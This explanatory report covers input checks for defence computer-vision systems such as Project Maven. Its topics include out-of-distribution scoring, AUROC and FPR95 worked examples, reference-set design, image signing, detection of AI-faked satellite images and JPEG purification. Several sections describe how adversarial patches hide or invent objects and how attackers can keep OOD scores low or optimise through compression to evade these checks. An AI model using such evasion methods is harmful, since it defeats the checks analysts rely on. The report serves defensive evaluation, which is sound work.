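# Input sanitisation and out-of-distribution detection for camera frames and satellite tiles in defence AI

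## What an input check does and the terms needed to judge it

Armed forces use computer-vision models to search images for vehicles, ships, aircraft and people. Drones, fixed cameras and satellites produce far more of these images than analysts can look at. A model returns an answer for every image it receives, including those that look nothing like its training data and those that someone has altered to mislead it. An input check is any step that cleans, rejects or flags an image before anyone uses the model's output on it. Cleaning, or sanitisation, means altering an image or masking part of it to remove content that could mislead the model. Flagging often relies on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which looks for inputs unlike the model's training data. Inputs that resemble the training data are in-distribution.

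Much of the research behind these checks uses civilian images. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 datasets for testing OOD detection. Eight come from driving, eight from industrial inspection, three from medical scans and two from remote sensing. The survey focuses on 3D applications, so its count doesn't cover the whole field, but a military user will find the same emphasis on street scenes elsewhere.

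### From the sensor to the analyst

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, gives the fullest public account of the processing chain. The model processes video one frame at a time. Satellite images are usually too large for the model, so software first cuts them into fixed-size pieces called tiles. An object detector then draws a labelled box around each object it finds. A classifier, which is a simpler kind of model, assigns one label to a whole image or cut-out.

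*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes what happens next. Detections from satellite and drone feeds appear inside a yellow box on the user's screen. The user can validate the label, compare the weapons available nearby and order a strike from the same interface. The model processes the imagery before a person reviews it because there is so much of it. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

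An input check can sit at several points along this chain. Before tiling, it can test whether the original file is intact and comes from the expected sensor. It can measure how unfamiliar a tile or frame is, or mask a suspicious region. It can also run beside the detector and use the detector's internal calculations. Checking only the finished boxes takes less computation, since most of a satellite image is empty ground, but it skips any object the detector missed.

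In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, describes the system's first deployment, in Somalia. The algorithms assessed each video frame separately, found an object in one and lost it in the next, and the boxes around objects flickered on and off. Analysts soon stopped using them. An input check that scored each frame separately could flicker in the same way, so its designer has to choose between flagging single frames and waiting for several suspect frames in a row.

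Wherever it is placed, the check can reject an image, clean it, flag it or pass it. Rejection leaves a gap in coverage, and an adversary who can trigger rejections at will can choose when those gaps occur. Cleaning may erase a real vehicle along with the misleading content. Flagging takes up an analyst's time. Passing the image has no immediate downside but leaves the user dependent on the detector.

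An input check can flag a particular image, which gives the analyst at the end of the chain a reason to slow down there. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, puts target detection among the AI components whose users can do little more than accept or reject an output. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, relates how one officer agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This is one officer's account and does not show that the outputs were wrong, but it does suggest that human validation can become very fast.

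### Project Maven in the snow

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024 and come from Bloomberg, according to the Kyiv Independent article *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024). Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell to 30% in snow.

York relays these numbers second-hand and does not say how many images were used, when the test took place or how often the system reported a tank where there was none. The article also gives no figure for soldiers in snow. That omission matters because snow can cover a tank as well as change the look of the ground around it. Part of the drop may therefore come from the task being harder for anyone, and only the rest from conditions absent from the model's training.

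Manson's later account supports the second explanation, at least in part. She said in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Manson, 2026), that the AI in the first days of the 2022 invasion "wasn't adapted to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". The Americans gathered more satellite images, had the algorithms retrained overnight on the column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and began to find things. If the new training data helped, unfamiliarity was part of the problem.

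Maven's current performance in snow is not public. Manson told Hendrix that in Ukraine the system "still wasn't good enough", although it was useful enough for its supporters to argue its case inside the military. Kraus reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which ran the effort, passed the Ukrainians as many as 267 potential targets in one day with Maven's help, but this count does not measure accuracy. CSIS describes a dramatic improvement since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but that assessment concerned the productivity of the whole platform, not just the detector. None of these accounts gives a newer figure for snow, and one is unlikely to appear soon because the programme is so secret. Kraus reports that its budget is classified and that it has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

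Although weakly documented, the case shows why a defence user would want an input check. A box around a supposed tank looks the same on the screen in January as in July, but if the 2024 figures are roughly right, it deserved about half as much trust in January. A check that flagged snow-covered tiles could have warned the analyst that the usual accuracy no longer applied, though it would not have found the missed tanks.

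### A familiar image, a benign shift or an attack

Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of unfamiliar input: objects of a class absent from training, such as a kangaroo in front of a car trained on city streets; known objects with unusual features, such as a vehicle with a large bullbar; and changes of appearance caused by light or weather. They also distinguish two broader kinds of shift. Semantic shift changes the distribution of labels, P(Y), usually because new classes appear, and the images change with them. Covariate shift changes only the distribution of images, P(X), while the classes stay the same.

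A tank in snow is a covariate shift, and a type of launcher missing from the training data is a semantic shift. A defence user needs warning of both, but Li and colleagues note that research labelled OOD detection concentrates on semantic shift. A method that excels at spotting new classes may therefore have had little testing on known vehicles in bad weather.

Most OOD checks produce one number, the OOD score, which rises as an input becomes less like a reference set of stored images or features. The check flags an image when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. The score measures resemblance, not intent, so quite different situations can trigger the same flag.

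Many flags will come from benign shifts, meaning unfamiliar inputs with no hostile cause, such as those produced by snow or a new sensor. Manson gave Hendrix another example from trials of small drone boats, where sea spray on the lens could interrupt an algorithm's tracking of a vessel. A good OOD check should flag such images even though no attack caused the change.

The reverse error, in which an attacked image receives a low score, is more dangerous. An attacker can change pixels so slightly that the image stays close to the original by most measures of similarity. Even a conspicuous patch may barely change a score averaged over the whole tile, since a patch of 20 by 20 pixels covers only about 0.1% of a tile of 640 by 640. An attacker who knows about the check can also design the image to keep its score low. A low score therefore means only that the image resembles the reference set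 by one particular measure, and the image may still be unsafe.

### Attacks on the file and attacks on the scene

The most common attack in research on object detectors is the adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern optimised to make a model err. A computer adjusts the pattern step by step, keeping the changes that push the model's output further from the truth. To a person, the result may look like an abstract print. Other attacks spread faint changes over the entire image, which works well on a digital file but is much harder to do in a physical landscape.

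A hiding attack makes the model miss a real object, so a vehicle in plain view receives no box. An appearing attack makes the model report an object that is not there, which can waste an analyst's attention or, further down the chain, a weapon. A check on finished boxes may catch an appearing attack, because the false object has a box to examine. It cannot catch a hiding attack, because the hidden object has no box, so only a check on the whole frame or tile can help.

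Where the attacker intervenes also matters. A digital attack alters the file somewhere between the sensor and the model. The attacker needs access to that path, but can then set every pixel exactly. A physical attack alters the scene before the sensor records it. This requires no access to any computer, but the attacker's pattern has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light, as well as lens blur and image compression. File integrity tests can expose a digital attack but not a physical one, because when a camera photographs a vehicle carrying an adversarial patch, the image file itself has not been tampered with.

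Image resolution limits what a physical attacker can do against overhead imagery. Ground sample distance is the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 50 centimetres, a patch one metre square fills four pixels, too few to hold much of a pattern. At one centimetre, which a low-flying drone might achieve, the same patch fills 10,000 pixels. Attacks and defences tested on ground-level photographs, where patches are large and sharp, may face a different problem in satellite tiles.

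There is little public evidence of how well such attacks work against fielded military systems. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), an announcement by the Pentagon's research agency, acknowledges that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings. The results may not carry over to operations. The programme manager added that no well-developed capability existed for assessing deployed battlefield AI for vulnerabilities. DARPA's response was SABER, a 24-month programme in which teams playing the adversary attack autonomous ground and air systems in realistic settings.

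### Ten images and the measures of a check

Two rates describe a check meant to catch attacks. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and the miss rate is the share of attacked inputs it fails to flag. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Papers on OOD detection usually report two other measures, AUROC and FPR95. In an invented example that shows how all four relate, a tester runs ten tiles through a check and sorts them by OOD score. The training data contained neither snow nor patches, so the tester counts tiles with either as OOD.

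| Tile | Content | Tester's label | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Familiar scene | In-distribution | 0.05 |
| B | Familiar scene | In-distribution | 0.10 |
| C | Familiar scene | In-distribution | 0.20 |
| D | Familiar scene | In-distribution | 0.30 |
| E | Adversarial patch | OOD | 0.40 |
| F | Snow | OOD | 0.50 |
| G | Snow | OOD | 0.60 |
| H | Familiar scene | In-distribution | 0.65 |
| I | Adversarial patch | OOD | 0.80 |
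| J | Snow | OOD | 0.90 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Five OOD tiles and five in-distribution tiles make 25 pairs. The OOD tile scores higher in every pair except the three that match tile H with E, F and G, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it requires no threshold, but it doesn't measure how well a check performs at any particular alarm setting.

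FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate reaches 95%. Papers differ on which class they call positive.

If OOD is the positive class, the threshold must be low enough to flag 95% of the OOD tiles. With only five OOD tiles, that means flagging all of them, so the threshold must be just below tile E's 0.40. This also flags H, one of the five familiar tiles, so FPR95 is 20%.

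If in-distribution is now the positive class, a true positive is a familiar tile that passes. The threshold must rise to just above tile H's score of 0.65 for all five familiar tiles to pass. Three of the five OOD tiles (E, F and G) then pass too, so FPR95 is 60%.

The scores have not changed, and neither has the AUROC, which is the same whichever class is positive. FPR95 does depend on that choice. If unfamiliar images are the positive class, it is the share of familiar images flagged when the check catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. If familiar images are the positive class, it is the share of unfamiliar images that get through when the check accepts 95% of familiar ones. FPR95 figures from different papers can't be meaningfully compared until the reader knows which convention each paper used. Real tests also need far more than ten images, because in such a small set a single odd tile such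 as H can decide the result.

The results change again if the check is judged on how well it detects attacks. With a threshold of 0.55, it flags G, H, I and J. Counting snow as harmless, eight of the ten tiles are harmless, and the check flags three of them, a false alarm rate of 37.5%. It catches one of the two patched tiles, I, and misses the other, E, a miss rate of 50%. Only one of the four flagged tiles is an attack, and that share would be smaller in a real feed, where attacks would be much rarer than two in ten. When each patched tile is paired with each harmless one, the patched tile has the higher score in 11 of 16 pairs, so the AUROC drops from 0.88 to 0.69.

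## Deciding which inputs count as familiar

If the training data in the ten-tile example had included a few snowy weeks, the three snow tiles would have counted as familiar and the AUROC would have been lower, even with every score unchanged. The designer of a check therefore has to decide what counts as familiar before comparing scores, which in practice means assembling the reference set.

### What the reference set should hold

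Training data may not match the conditions a model is meant for, even though it is the obvious starting point for deciding which inputs are familiar. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, examined a detector that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. They first wrote down its intended operating conditions, which included clear daylight, a fully visible runway and a position within a defined approach path. Only 64% of the 12,212 synthetic images in a public training set came from within that path. They removed the others before training, but a check built on the full set would have treated those images as familiar.

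A defence user can start from a similar specification, listing the sensors, ground sample distances, regions, seasons, viewing angles, times of day and weather the model has to handle. The reference set needs images from each of these conditions and from the combinations likely to occur. For instance, images from summer afternoons and winter noons do not cover the long shadows of a winter afternoon.

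Sensors need the most care because a new sensor changes every pixel. An infrared camera records heat rather than reflected light, so a vehicle with a warm engine looks different from the same vehicle in a colour image. Even two colour cameras can differ in sharpness, compression and colour balance.

Regions are harder to cover because public data is uneven. In *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions*, Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025) note that satellite data from Africa and Oceania is scarce. A force deploying there would have to collect much of its own reference imagery.

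A drop in accuracy that appears to come from a change of region can come from a change of season. Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, tested a model that identifies crops from three satellite images taken on different dates. It was trained on about 5,000 samples, all from the United States. Across 37 sites in 12 countries, its mean accuracy fell from 0.65 in the United States to 0.40 in Europe. The researchers then kept the location fixed and changed only the dates. Accuracy collapsed when the dates missed the local growing season, which suggests that timing caused much of the apparent geographic decline. In the affected scenes, the model still gave confident labels to 12–51% of the area, and those labels were almost always wrong. Crops change far more over a year than vehicles do, so these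 figures do not transfer to vehicle detection. But vehicles often appear against fields, and a reference set organised by calendar month would mix very different landscapes.

Viewing angle, time of day and weather are easy to record when an image is taken but hard to reconstruct later. Dario and colleagues had the aircraft's position and attitude for the runway images but no weather data, so they could not test whether an image met the weather condition they had set.

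A large set of images can also cover fewer conditions than its size suggests. Dario and colleagues put all images of a given runway into either the training or the validation set, because images of one runway are too similar to test anything new. Ten thousand tiles cut from a single satellite pass likewise share one sensor, one sun angle and one day's weather. If a tester splits those tiles between the reference set and the test set, the check will look better than it is.

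### Why a pooled set hides gaps

Dario and colleagues also built a simple check that measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, edge content and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are). It flags an image if any of the four values lies in the extreme tail of the training data, for example the outermost 1%.

A brightness check can miss faults when two sensors share a reference set. As an invented example, suppose that on a scale from 0 to 1, a colour camera's daytime frames have a brightness of 0.35 to 0.70 and an infrared camera's frames 0.05 to 0.30. A check using the pooled set would accept anything from 0.05 to 0.70. If mud covers half the colour camera's lens and brightness drops to 0.15, the frame passes because that value is normal for the infrared camera. A separate reference set for the colour camera would expose the fault. More elaborate scores can represent several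 clusters of images, but they may also accept a colour frame because it resembles infrared ones, unless they take the sensor into account.

Pooled error rates also hide gaps. Suppose a reference set contains 10,000 harmless tiles, 100 of them snowy, and the check flags exactly those 100. The overall false alarm rate is 1%, but the rate in snow is 100%. Reporting the rate for snow separately would reveal the gap.

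The drawback of separate sets is that each contains fewer images. Three sensors, four seasons, five terrains and three times of day make 180 combinations, and many of them will be empty. A reasonable compromise is one set per sensor, subdivided by terrain or season where there are enough images. Error rates should still be reported for each combination, even where several share a set. The report should also list the empty combinations, because nobody has evidence that the check works there. With this arrangement, the check also depends on accurate sensor labels, since a mislabelled image is compared with the wrong set.

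### Near and far shifts

Both covariate shifts (known classes that look different) and semantic shifts (new classes) can be near to the training data or far from it.

| Shift | Overhead example | Ground-camera example |
|---|---|---|
| Near covariate | Known vehicles on the same plain a month later | A known truck in light rain |
| Far covariate | Known vehicles in infrared, after training on colour images | The same truck at night in thick fog |
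| Near semantic | A new missile launcher on a familiar truck chassis | A new armoured car in a column of known ones |
| Far semantic | An offshore wind farm, after training on land vehicles | A herd of cattle at a vehicle checkpoint |

Researchers define distance from the training data differently. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) describes near datasets as usually similar to the training data in content and style, which makes them harder to detect. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) instead ranks datasets by degree of covariate shift. A reader comparing results for "near" shifts therefore has to check which images each study used.

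Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, created both kinds of shift from a set of European satellite images with ten land-cover classes. For a covariate shift, they trained a model on the western half of the area and tested it on the eastern half. For semantic shifts, they left out one class at a time and tested whether a check could recognise it as new. Sea and lake images were easy to recognise, with an FPR95 of zero whichever layer of the network supplied the features, but for highways it ranged from 8% to 83% depending on the layer. This is probably because a highway occupies a narrow strip of an image otherwise full of familiar fields or buildings. A new launcher on a known chassis poses a similar problem, since most of what appears in the frame is familiar.

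### Flagging harm instead of mere difference

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used set of tests on ordinary photographs, counts a known class under new conditions as in-distribution. Under that rule, a check should not flag a tank in snow if the model was trained to recognise tanks. This suits a researcher who wants models to cope with change, but not an analyst whose detector may lose half its accuracy in snow.

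*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) discusses an alternative called failure detection, in which a known object under new conditions counts as in-distribution only if the model classifies it correctly. Under this definition, the detector should pass a snowy tile that the model classifies correctly and flag one that it misclassifies.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue for judging every check this way in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022). In one of their examples, a model's accuracy on small photographs falls from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38% as the images become brighter. No step clearly separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They also simulated a perfect OOD detector in 54 combinations of test data and network. Even when the unfamiliar images all came from new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the model's errors, because the model also makes mistakes on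 familiar images. It did worse on covariate shifts and attacks.

The runway check has the opposite problem. In heavy simulated fog, the detector was still right on about 71% of images. The check rejected 96% of the images the detector got wrong, but also 94% of those it got right, so it was little better than discarding everything. Dario and colleagues consider this high rejection rate acceptable because corrupted images are relatively rare in practice. That argument is weaker for a military camera, which may operate in fog or snow for weeks.

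A tester can find out which changes do harm by degrading labelled images step by step and recording where the detector's accuracy drops below an acceptable level. *CDAO JATIC* (2024), an announcement by the US software company Kitware, describes the Natural Robustness Toolkit, which the company develops for a Pentagon testing programme. The toolkit supports this kind of test by altering images to imitate the effects of specific sensors. The announcement gives no results from military models. Semantic shifts need no such test, because a classifier cannot correctly identify a class for which it has no label.

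### Judging a region, an object, a tile or a batch

A check on small pixel regions can detect a patch that would be lost in an average over the whole tile. It is less suited to changes that affect the entire scene, because a white square could be snow or an ordinary roof. It also makes many more decisions. A 640 by 640 pixel tile contains 1,024 squares of 20 by 20 pixels, so a check that flags 1% of harmless squares will flag an average of about ten per harmless tile.

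An object-level check compares the contents of each detected box with stored examples of the same class. It is well suited to spotting an unfamiliar type of vehicle because the surrounding landscape has less influence on the score. Because it only examines finished boxes, it cannot check objects the detector missed.

A score for the whole tile or frame can change in response to fog, snow or a failing sensor even when the detector finds no objects, but a single unfamiliar vehicle may barely affect the score.

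Some shifts are easier to detect in a batch of images than in a single image. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained classifiers on one set of aerial scenes and tested them on two others containing the same classes. The smallest model's score fell from 97.5% on images from the original set to 88.2% on the matching classes of one new set, and from 98.2% to 84.4% for the other. The largest model's score fell from 97.9% to 93.3% and from 98.8% to 91.5%. For the smallest model and the harder of the two new sets, six methods that score images one by one separated old images from new ones only moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77. Statistical tests on windows of 16, 32 or 64 images were generally more effective, and most of them improved as the windows grew. The published detection rate covers only windows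 of shifted images, so it does not show how often the tests would raise a false alarm.

A batch test cannot identify which image caused an alarm, and one attacked tile among 64 is unlikely to cause one. The test also cannot run until the window is full, and Almansour and Tonguz left this delay out of their timings. A drone camera running at 30 frames per second would collect 64 frames in about two seconds, but they would be nearly identical and would hardly amount to 64 separate observations.

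Monitoring a sequence can also help identify the cause of a shift. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) describes two running measures of evidence that together distinguish a degraded sensor from a new environment. They identified the correct cause in every scenario tested in a flight simulator and raised no false alerts. Real weather and sensor faults, which often occur together, would be a harder test.

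A defence user needs scores for more than one unit of input. Region scores are suited to detecting patches, object scores to detecting new equipment, and whole-tile and batch scores to detecting weather and sensor changes.

### What OpenEarthSensing and EarthShift found

*OpenEarthSensing* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 157,674 images in 189 categories, 152 of scenes and 37 of objects. The images fall into five domains, or groups with a common type of source: two of satellite colour images, one of aerial colour images, one of colour images from multispectral satellite data, and one of infrared images. The models train on 94 categories from one satellite domain. The other 95 categories serve as new ones, of which 48 are easy because they differ strongly from the training categories and 47 are hard because they are more similar.

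When the researchers switched to satellite colour images taken at other angles, heights, resolutions or times, average performance at telling known classes from new ones fell by about 20–30%. With a different type of imagery, such as infrared, it fell by about 30–40%. Xiang and colleagues conclude that existing methods often mistake known classes for new ones when the imaging conditions change. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) had similarly found that methods meant to find new classes relied heavily on covariate shift. For a military user, connecting a new sensor could therefore set off alarms about ordinary vehicles. Separate reference sets for each sensor are a plausible remedy, but OpenEarthSensing did not test them.

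The benchmark has other limits as a guide to military use. None of its ten broad categories is devoted to military equipment. Many of its object images are cut-outs from detection datasets, so a good result would not prove that a check can find an unfamiliar vehicle in a full tile. The aerial set also has 137 classes while the infrared set has 62, which makes it hard to attribute a difference in their results to the sensor alone.

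OpenEarthSensing tests whether a check can recognise unfamiliar images, while *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) measures how much such images reduce the model's own performance. It pairs datasets that differ in source, time, place or sensor and compares a model's performance inside and outside its training distribution. Its eight main models are geospatial foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of Earth imagery and then adapted to particular tasks. Across 11 tasks and five types of shift, these models consistently performed around 20% worse outside the training distribution, regardless of size, architecture or training method. General-purpose vision models and even conventional supervised ones were about as robust.

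A defence buyer therefore cannot assume that a larger or more specialised model will make an input check unnecessary. One robustness test is also not enough to decide which model to buy, because after full fine-tuning, each of the top three models in EarthShift ranked first on at least one type of shift, but none ranked first on more than two.

Paired datasets usually differ in several ways at once, so a drop in accuracy cannot be traced to location, sensor or season alone. Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge this weakness in their own experiment. Most of this evidence also concerns models that label scenes or land cover. *Introducing RWDS*, from the Qatari research institute QCRI, presents datasets for testing object detectors across climate zones, disaster types and regions. Their task is closer to surveillance, though their subject is humanitarian work.

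### When the reference set is stale, contaminated or incomplete

A reference set becomes outdated if it isn't updated when the world or the model changes. If an input check had kept its old reference set after Maven's overnight retraining in 2022, it could have continued to flag scenes that the new model handled well. It is worse to add snowy images to the reference set without retraining the model, because the check then stops flagging snowy scenes that the model still gets wrong. The model and its reference set therefore need matching versions.

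War also changes the landscape. The closest public substitute for such changes in the experiments by Ekim and colleagues is a set of satellite images from before and after a wildfire in Portugal. Even with the best of ten network layers, the FPR95 was 38%, and with several others it was above 80%. A check may therefore classify a burnt landscape as familiar even when the ground has visibly changed.

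A contaminated reference set already contains attacked images. If the check measures distance to the nearest stored image, one stored example of a patch can make later images with the same patch look familiar. Other checks draw a boundary around all the stored features, and a few odd images can stretch it. Guérin and colleagues saw this with ordinary errors. Their network misclassified only 127 of 50,000 training images, but these were often outliers that made the boundary much larger. Across all 54 combinations tested, removing misclassified training images raised the average share of model errors caught from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%.

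This gain is small, and the experiment did not involve deliberate contamination. The same filter could fail against an attack if the labels came from the model's own output, because the model's prediction would then match the wrong label and the filter would keep the attacked image. Images collected automatically during operations need an independent label before anyone adds them to the set.

Rare military equipment poses a different problem because the available images may lack variety. If the only 12 images of a launcher all come from one parade, the reference set will represent the parade ground as much as the launcher. The check may then flag the same vehicle in a forest or accept it as an ordinary truck. Synthetic images can add variety, but they differ from real ones. Dario and colleagues trained their runway detector only on synthetic images and excluded real footage from their test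 to avoid having to adapt the model to it.

Developers can partly test whether the check flags unfamiliar equipment by using the leave-one-out method that Ekim and colleagues applied to land cover. They remove one known vehicle type from both the training data and the reference set, retrain the model and measure how often the check flags that type. Repeating this for every type gives a range of detection rates, but the range applies only to new equipment about as distinctive as the types removed. For example, a check that flags a withheld tank among trucks may still miss a new launcher mounted on a familiar truck.

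## Verifying and cleaning an image before the model sees it

Comparing an image with a reference set makes sense only if the image came from the sensor, place and time given in its records. An input check can test this before any neural network runs. Cleaning the image can then weaken an attack hidden in the pixels.

### Checks that need no model

The easiest checks examine the file itself. Many high-resolution satellite sensors record brightness in 11 bits (values from 0 to 2,047), while ordinary image software usually saves 8 bits (0 to 255). If a feed normally delivers 11-bit files of a fixed size and one arrives as an 8-bit JPEG, some other program has handled it. Checking the format catches careless substitutions and processing errors, but an attacker who knows the expected format can copy it.

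Metadata, the record of time, position and sensor settings stored with an image, is also easy to edit, so the check should compare it with something the attacker does not control. A satellite's orbit is predictable, so its operator can calculate whether it could see the area at the stated time. The check can also compare the shadows in the image with the sun's height at that time. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre mast casts a shadow about 17 metres long on flat ground, or 35 pixels at a ground sample distance of 50 centimetres. At 60 degrees, the shadow is under 6 metres, or about 12 pixels. An old image with a new date may fail this test even if its format is perfect.

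The radiometric range is the span of pixel values that a sensor can plausibly produce with its current settings and lighting. Values outside this range point to a failing sensor, a wrong calibration file or a crude edit. A faint adversarial change usually stays within the range.

Frozen or replayed video is easy to spot if frames repeat exactly. Sensor noise makes successive raw frames differ slightly even when nothing moves, so an exact repeat means the feed has stalled or someone is replaying a recording. Software can find repeats by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from all the pixels in a frame. The test is less reliable after video compression, which can make frames of a still scene identical. An attacker can also defeat the test by adding a little noise to a recording, but an operator can then turn the camera slightly and check that the view shifts.

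Cryptographic signing gives stronger protection. The sensor computes a hash of the image, its timestamp and a running number, then signs the hash with a secret key. The receiver recomputes the hash and verifies the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single pixel makes verification fail, and the timestamp and running number let the receiver detect a replayed image. Legitimate processing also changes pixels, so software that corrects a satellite image's geometry, compresses it or cuts it into tiles has to verify the signature on its input and sign its output. This has to continue all the way to the model, because any gap leaves room for a digital attack.

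| Check | What it can stop | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Format, dimensions and bit depth | Careless file substitution | A fake saved in the expected format |
| Metadata against orbit, flight log and shadows | An old image, or one of another place, with a new label | A small edit to a current image |
| Radiometric range | Crude edits and sensor faults | Faint changes to ordinary pixel values |
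| Duplicate frames | Stalled feeds and exact replays | A replay with added noise |
| Signing from sensor to model | Any change made after signing | Tampering before signing, or with a stolen key |

None of these checks, signing included, stops a pattern that is physically present in the scene.

### Altered and AI-generated satellite images

Signing cannot authenticate images from outside the chain, such as those an analyst finds online. Early in the 2026 war between Iran and the US and Israel, the Tehran Times, a state-linked newspaper, posted two satellite images on X that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. DW's *Fact check* (2026) traced the first to a Google Earth image of a US naval base in Bahrain from February 2025. The second was an AI-altered version of the first. The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*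 pointed out that a row of cars stood in identical positions in both images. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* noted extra buildings in the second image and reported that Google's detection tool had found SynthID, an invisible watermark for output from Google's AI software.

Checking the place and date would have exposed this fake, but checking only whether the base had been attacked would not, because Iran did strike it and DW notes that genuine satellite images show damage there. A watermark helps when there is one, but its absence proves little because an attacker can use software that does not add it. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* points out, about another picture from the war, that a watermark also does not show whether AI created the whole image or altered a real one.

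These fakes reached the public, and the reports do not describe one reaching a military detector. But DW says AI tools have made it trivial to add apparent damage to a real satellite image. In July 2026, Google added AI to satellite images, which alarmed journalists and open-source analysts (Brumfiel, 2026, *Google adds AI to satellite images, raising fears of deepfakes*).

If an image has no watermark, software has to look for traces left by the image generator. Many methods for finding fake faces rely on blinking or skin texture. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) observes that satellite images have neither. Some detectors of fake satellite images use broad features of the content, and others use low-level traces such as noise or texture. Software can isolate the noise by subtracting a smoothed copy of the image from the original. The faint remainder, called the noise residual, differs between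 cameras and generators. Developers then train a classifier on genuine and fake examples.

Such classifiers do very well on fakes from a generator whose images they were trained on. In *TerraDiT* (2026), even a network with a single convolution layer, trained separately for each test, scored about 93–99% at recognising satellite images from one popular generator. Fakes from new generators are harder to detect. *GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 18,410 genuine, synthetic and altered overhead images. Each detector was trained on part of the set, then tested on familiar material, fakes from new generators and genuine images from new sources.

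| Detector | Accuracy on familiar sources and generators | Fakes caught from new generators | Genuine images accepted from new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 79% | 82% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 83% | 54% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 72% | 93% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 78% | 79% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 72% | 68% |

The last column may matter most to a force that changes its sensors. Co-Spy misclassified 46% of genuine images from new sources as fake, compared with 10% from familiar ones. Even DINOv3-sup, which did best in this column, would raise about 70 false alarms per 1,000 genuine images. A fake-image detector, like an OOD check, therefore needs testing on every sensor it will be used with.

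*SimLBR* (Dhakal, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) detects fake images by learning a tight boundary around genuine ones, on the reasoning that genuine images change much less over time than fakes do. That assumption suits ordinary photographs, but GDD, which shares three authors with *SimLBR*, found that the approach can cause trouble in remote sensing, where sensors and processing vary so much. Dhakal and colleagues also tried training on genuine images alone and flagging anything unusual. This did substantially worse because convincing fakes lie close to real images in the feature space, so an OOD score is a poor substitute for a fake-image detector.

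Detection of images from new generators may be improvable. Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-distribution AI-generated image detection with zero-phase deconvolution for residual whitening*, evened out the patterns in the noise residual so that the classifier could not rely on one generator's signature. This improved detection by 12.6% on average compared with training on the original images.

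When an image has been altered, analysts also need to know which part is false. Arndt and colleagues measured how well software could outline edited areas, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed pixels and falsely marked ones. A model called TruFor scored 0.95 on the satellite dataset it was trained on but only 0.27 on GDD. Training on GDD raised that to 0.80. The model still had particular trouble with objects copied from elsewhere in the same image, probably because the copy has the same sensor noise as its surroundings. This matters for defence because duplicating a parked aircraft is an obvious way to inflate a count.

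Fake-image detection should come before cleaning, because cleaning can remove the traces that detectors need. In tests by Dhakal and colleagues on ordinary images from 16 generators, JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the accuracy of two detectors, AIDE from 93% to 71% and SimLBR from 88% to 79%.

### Compression, rounding, smoothing and resizing

Whole-image cleaning, unlike masking, mainly defends against faint changes spread across a digital image. Tests measure clean accuracy, which is the share of harmless images the model gets right after cleaning, and robust accuracy, which is the share it gets right under attack. Many tests let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a limit written as 8/255.

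JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, more heavily at lower quality settings. This rounding can remove a faint attack, along with faint detail that the detector needs.

How well JPEG compression protects a model depends heavily on what the attacker expects. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked a vision-language model answering questions about 126 photographs containing text. With JPEG at quality 20, robust accuracy was 66.9% against attacks prepared for qualities of 60 to 95. It fell to 57.1% when they added an attack prepared for qualities of 10 to 95, although the attacker still did not know which setting the defender used. They also cite an earlier test in which JPEG cut an attack's success rate from 93.3%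 to 21.6%, but optimising the attack through the compression step raised it to 53.3%.

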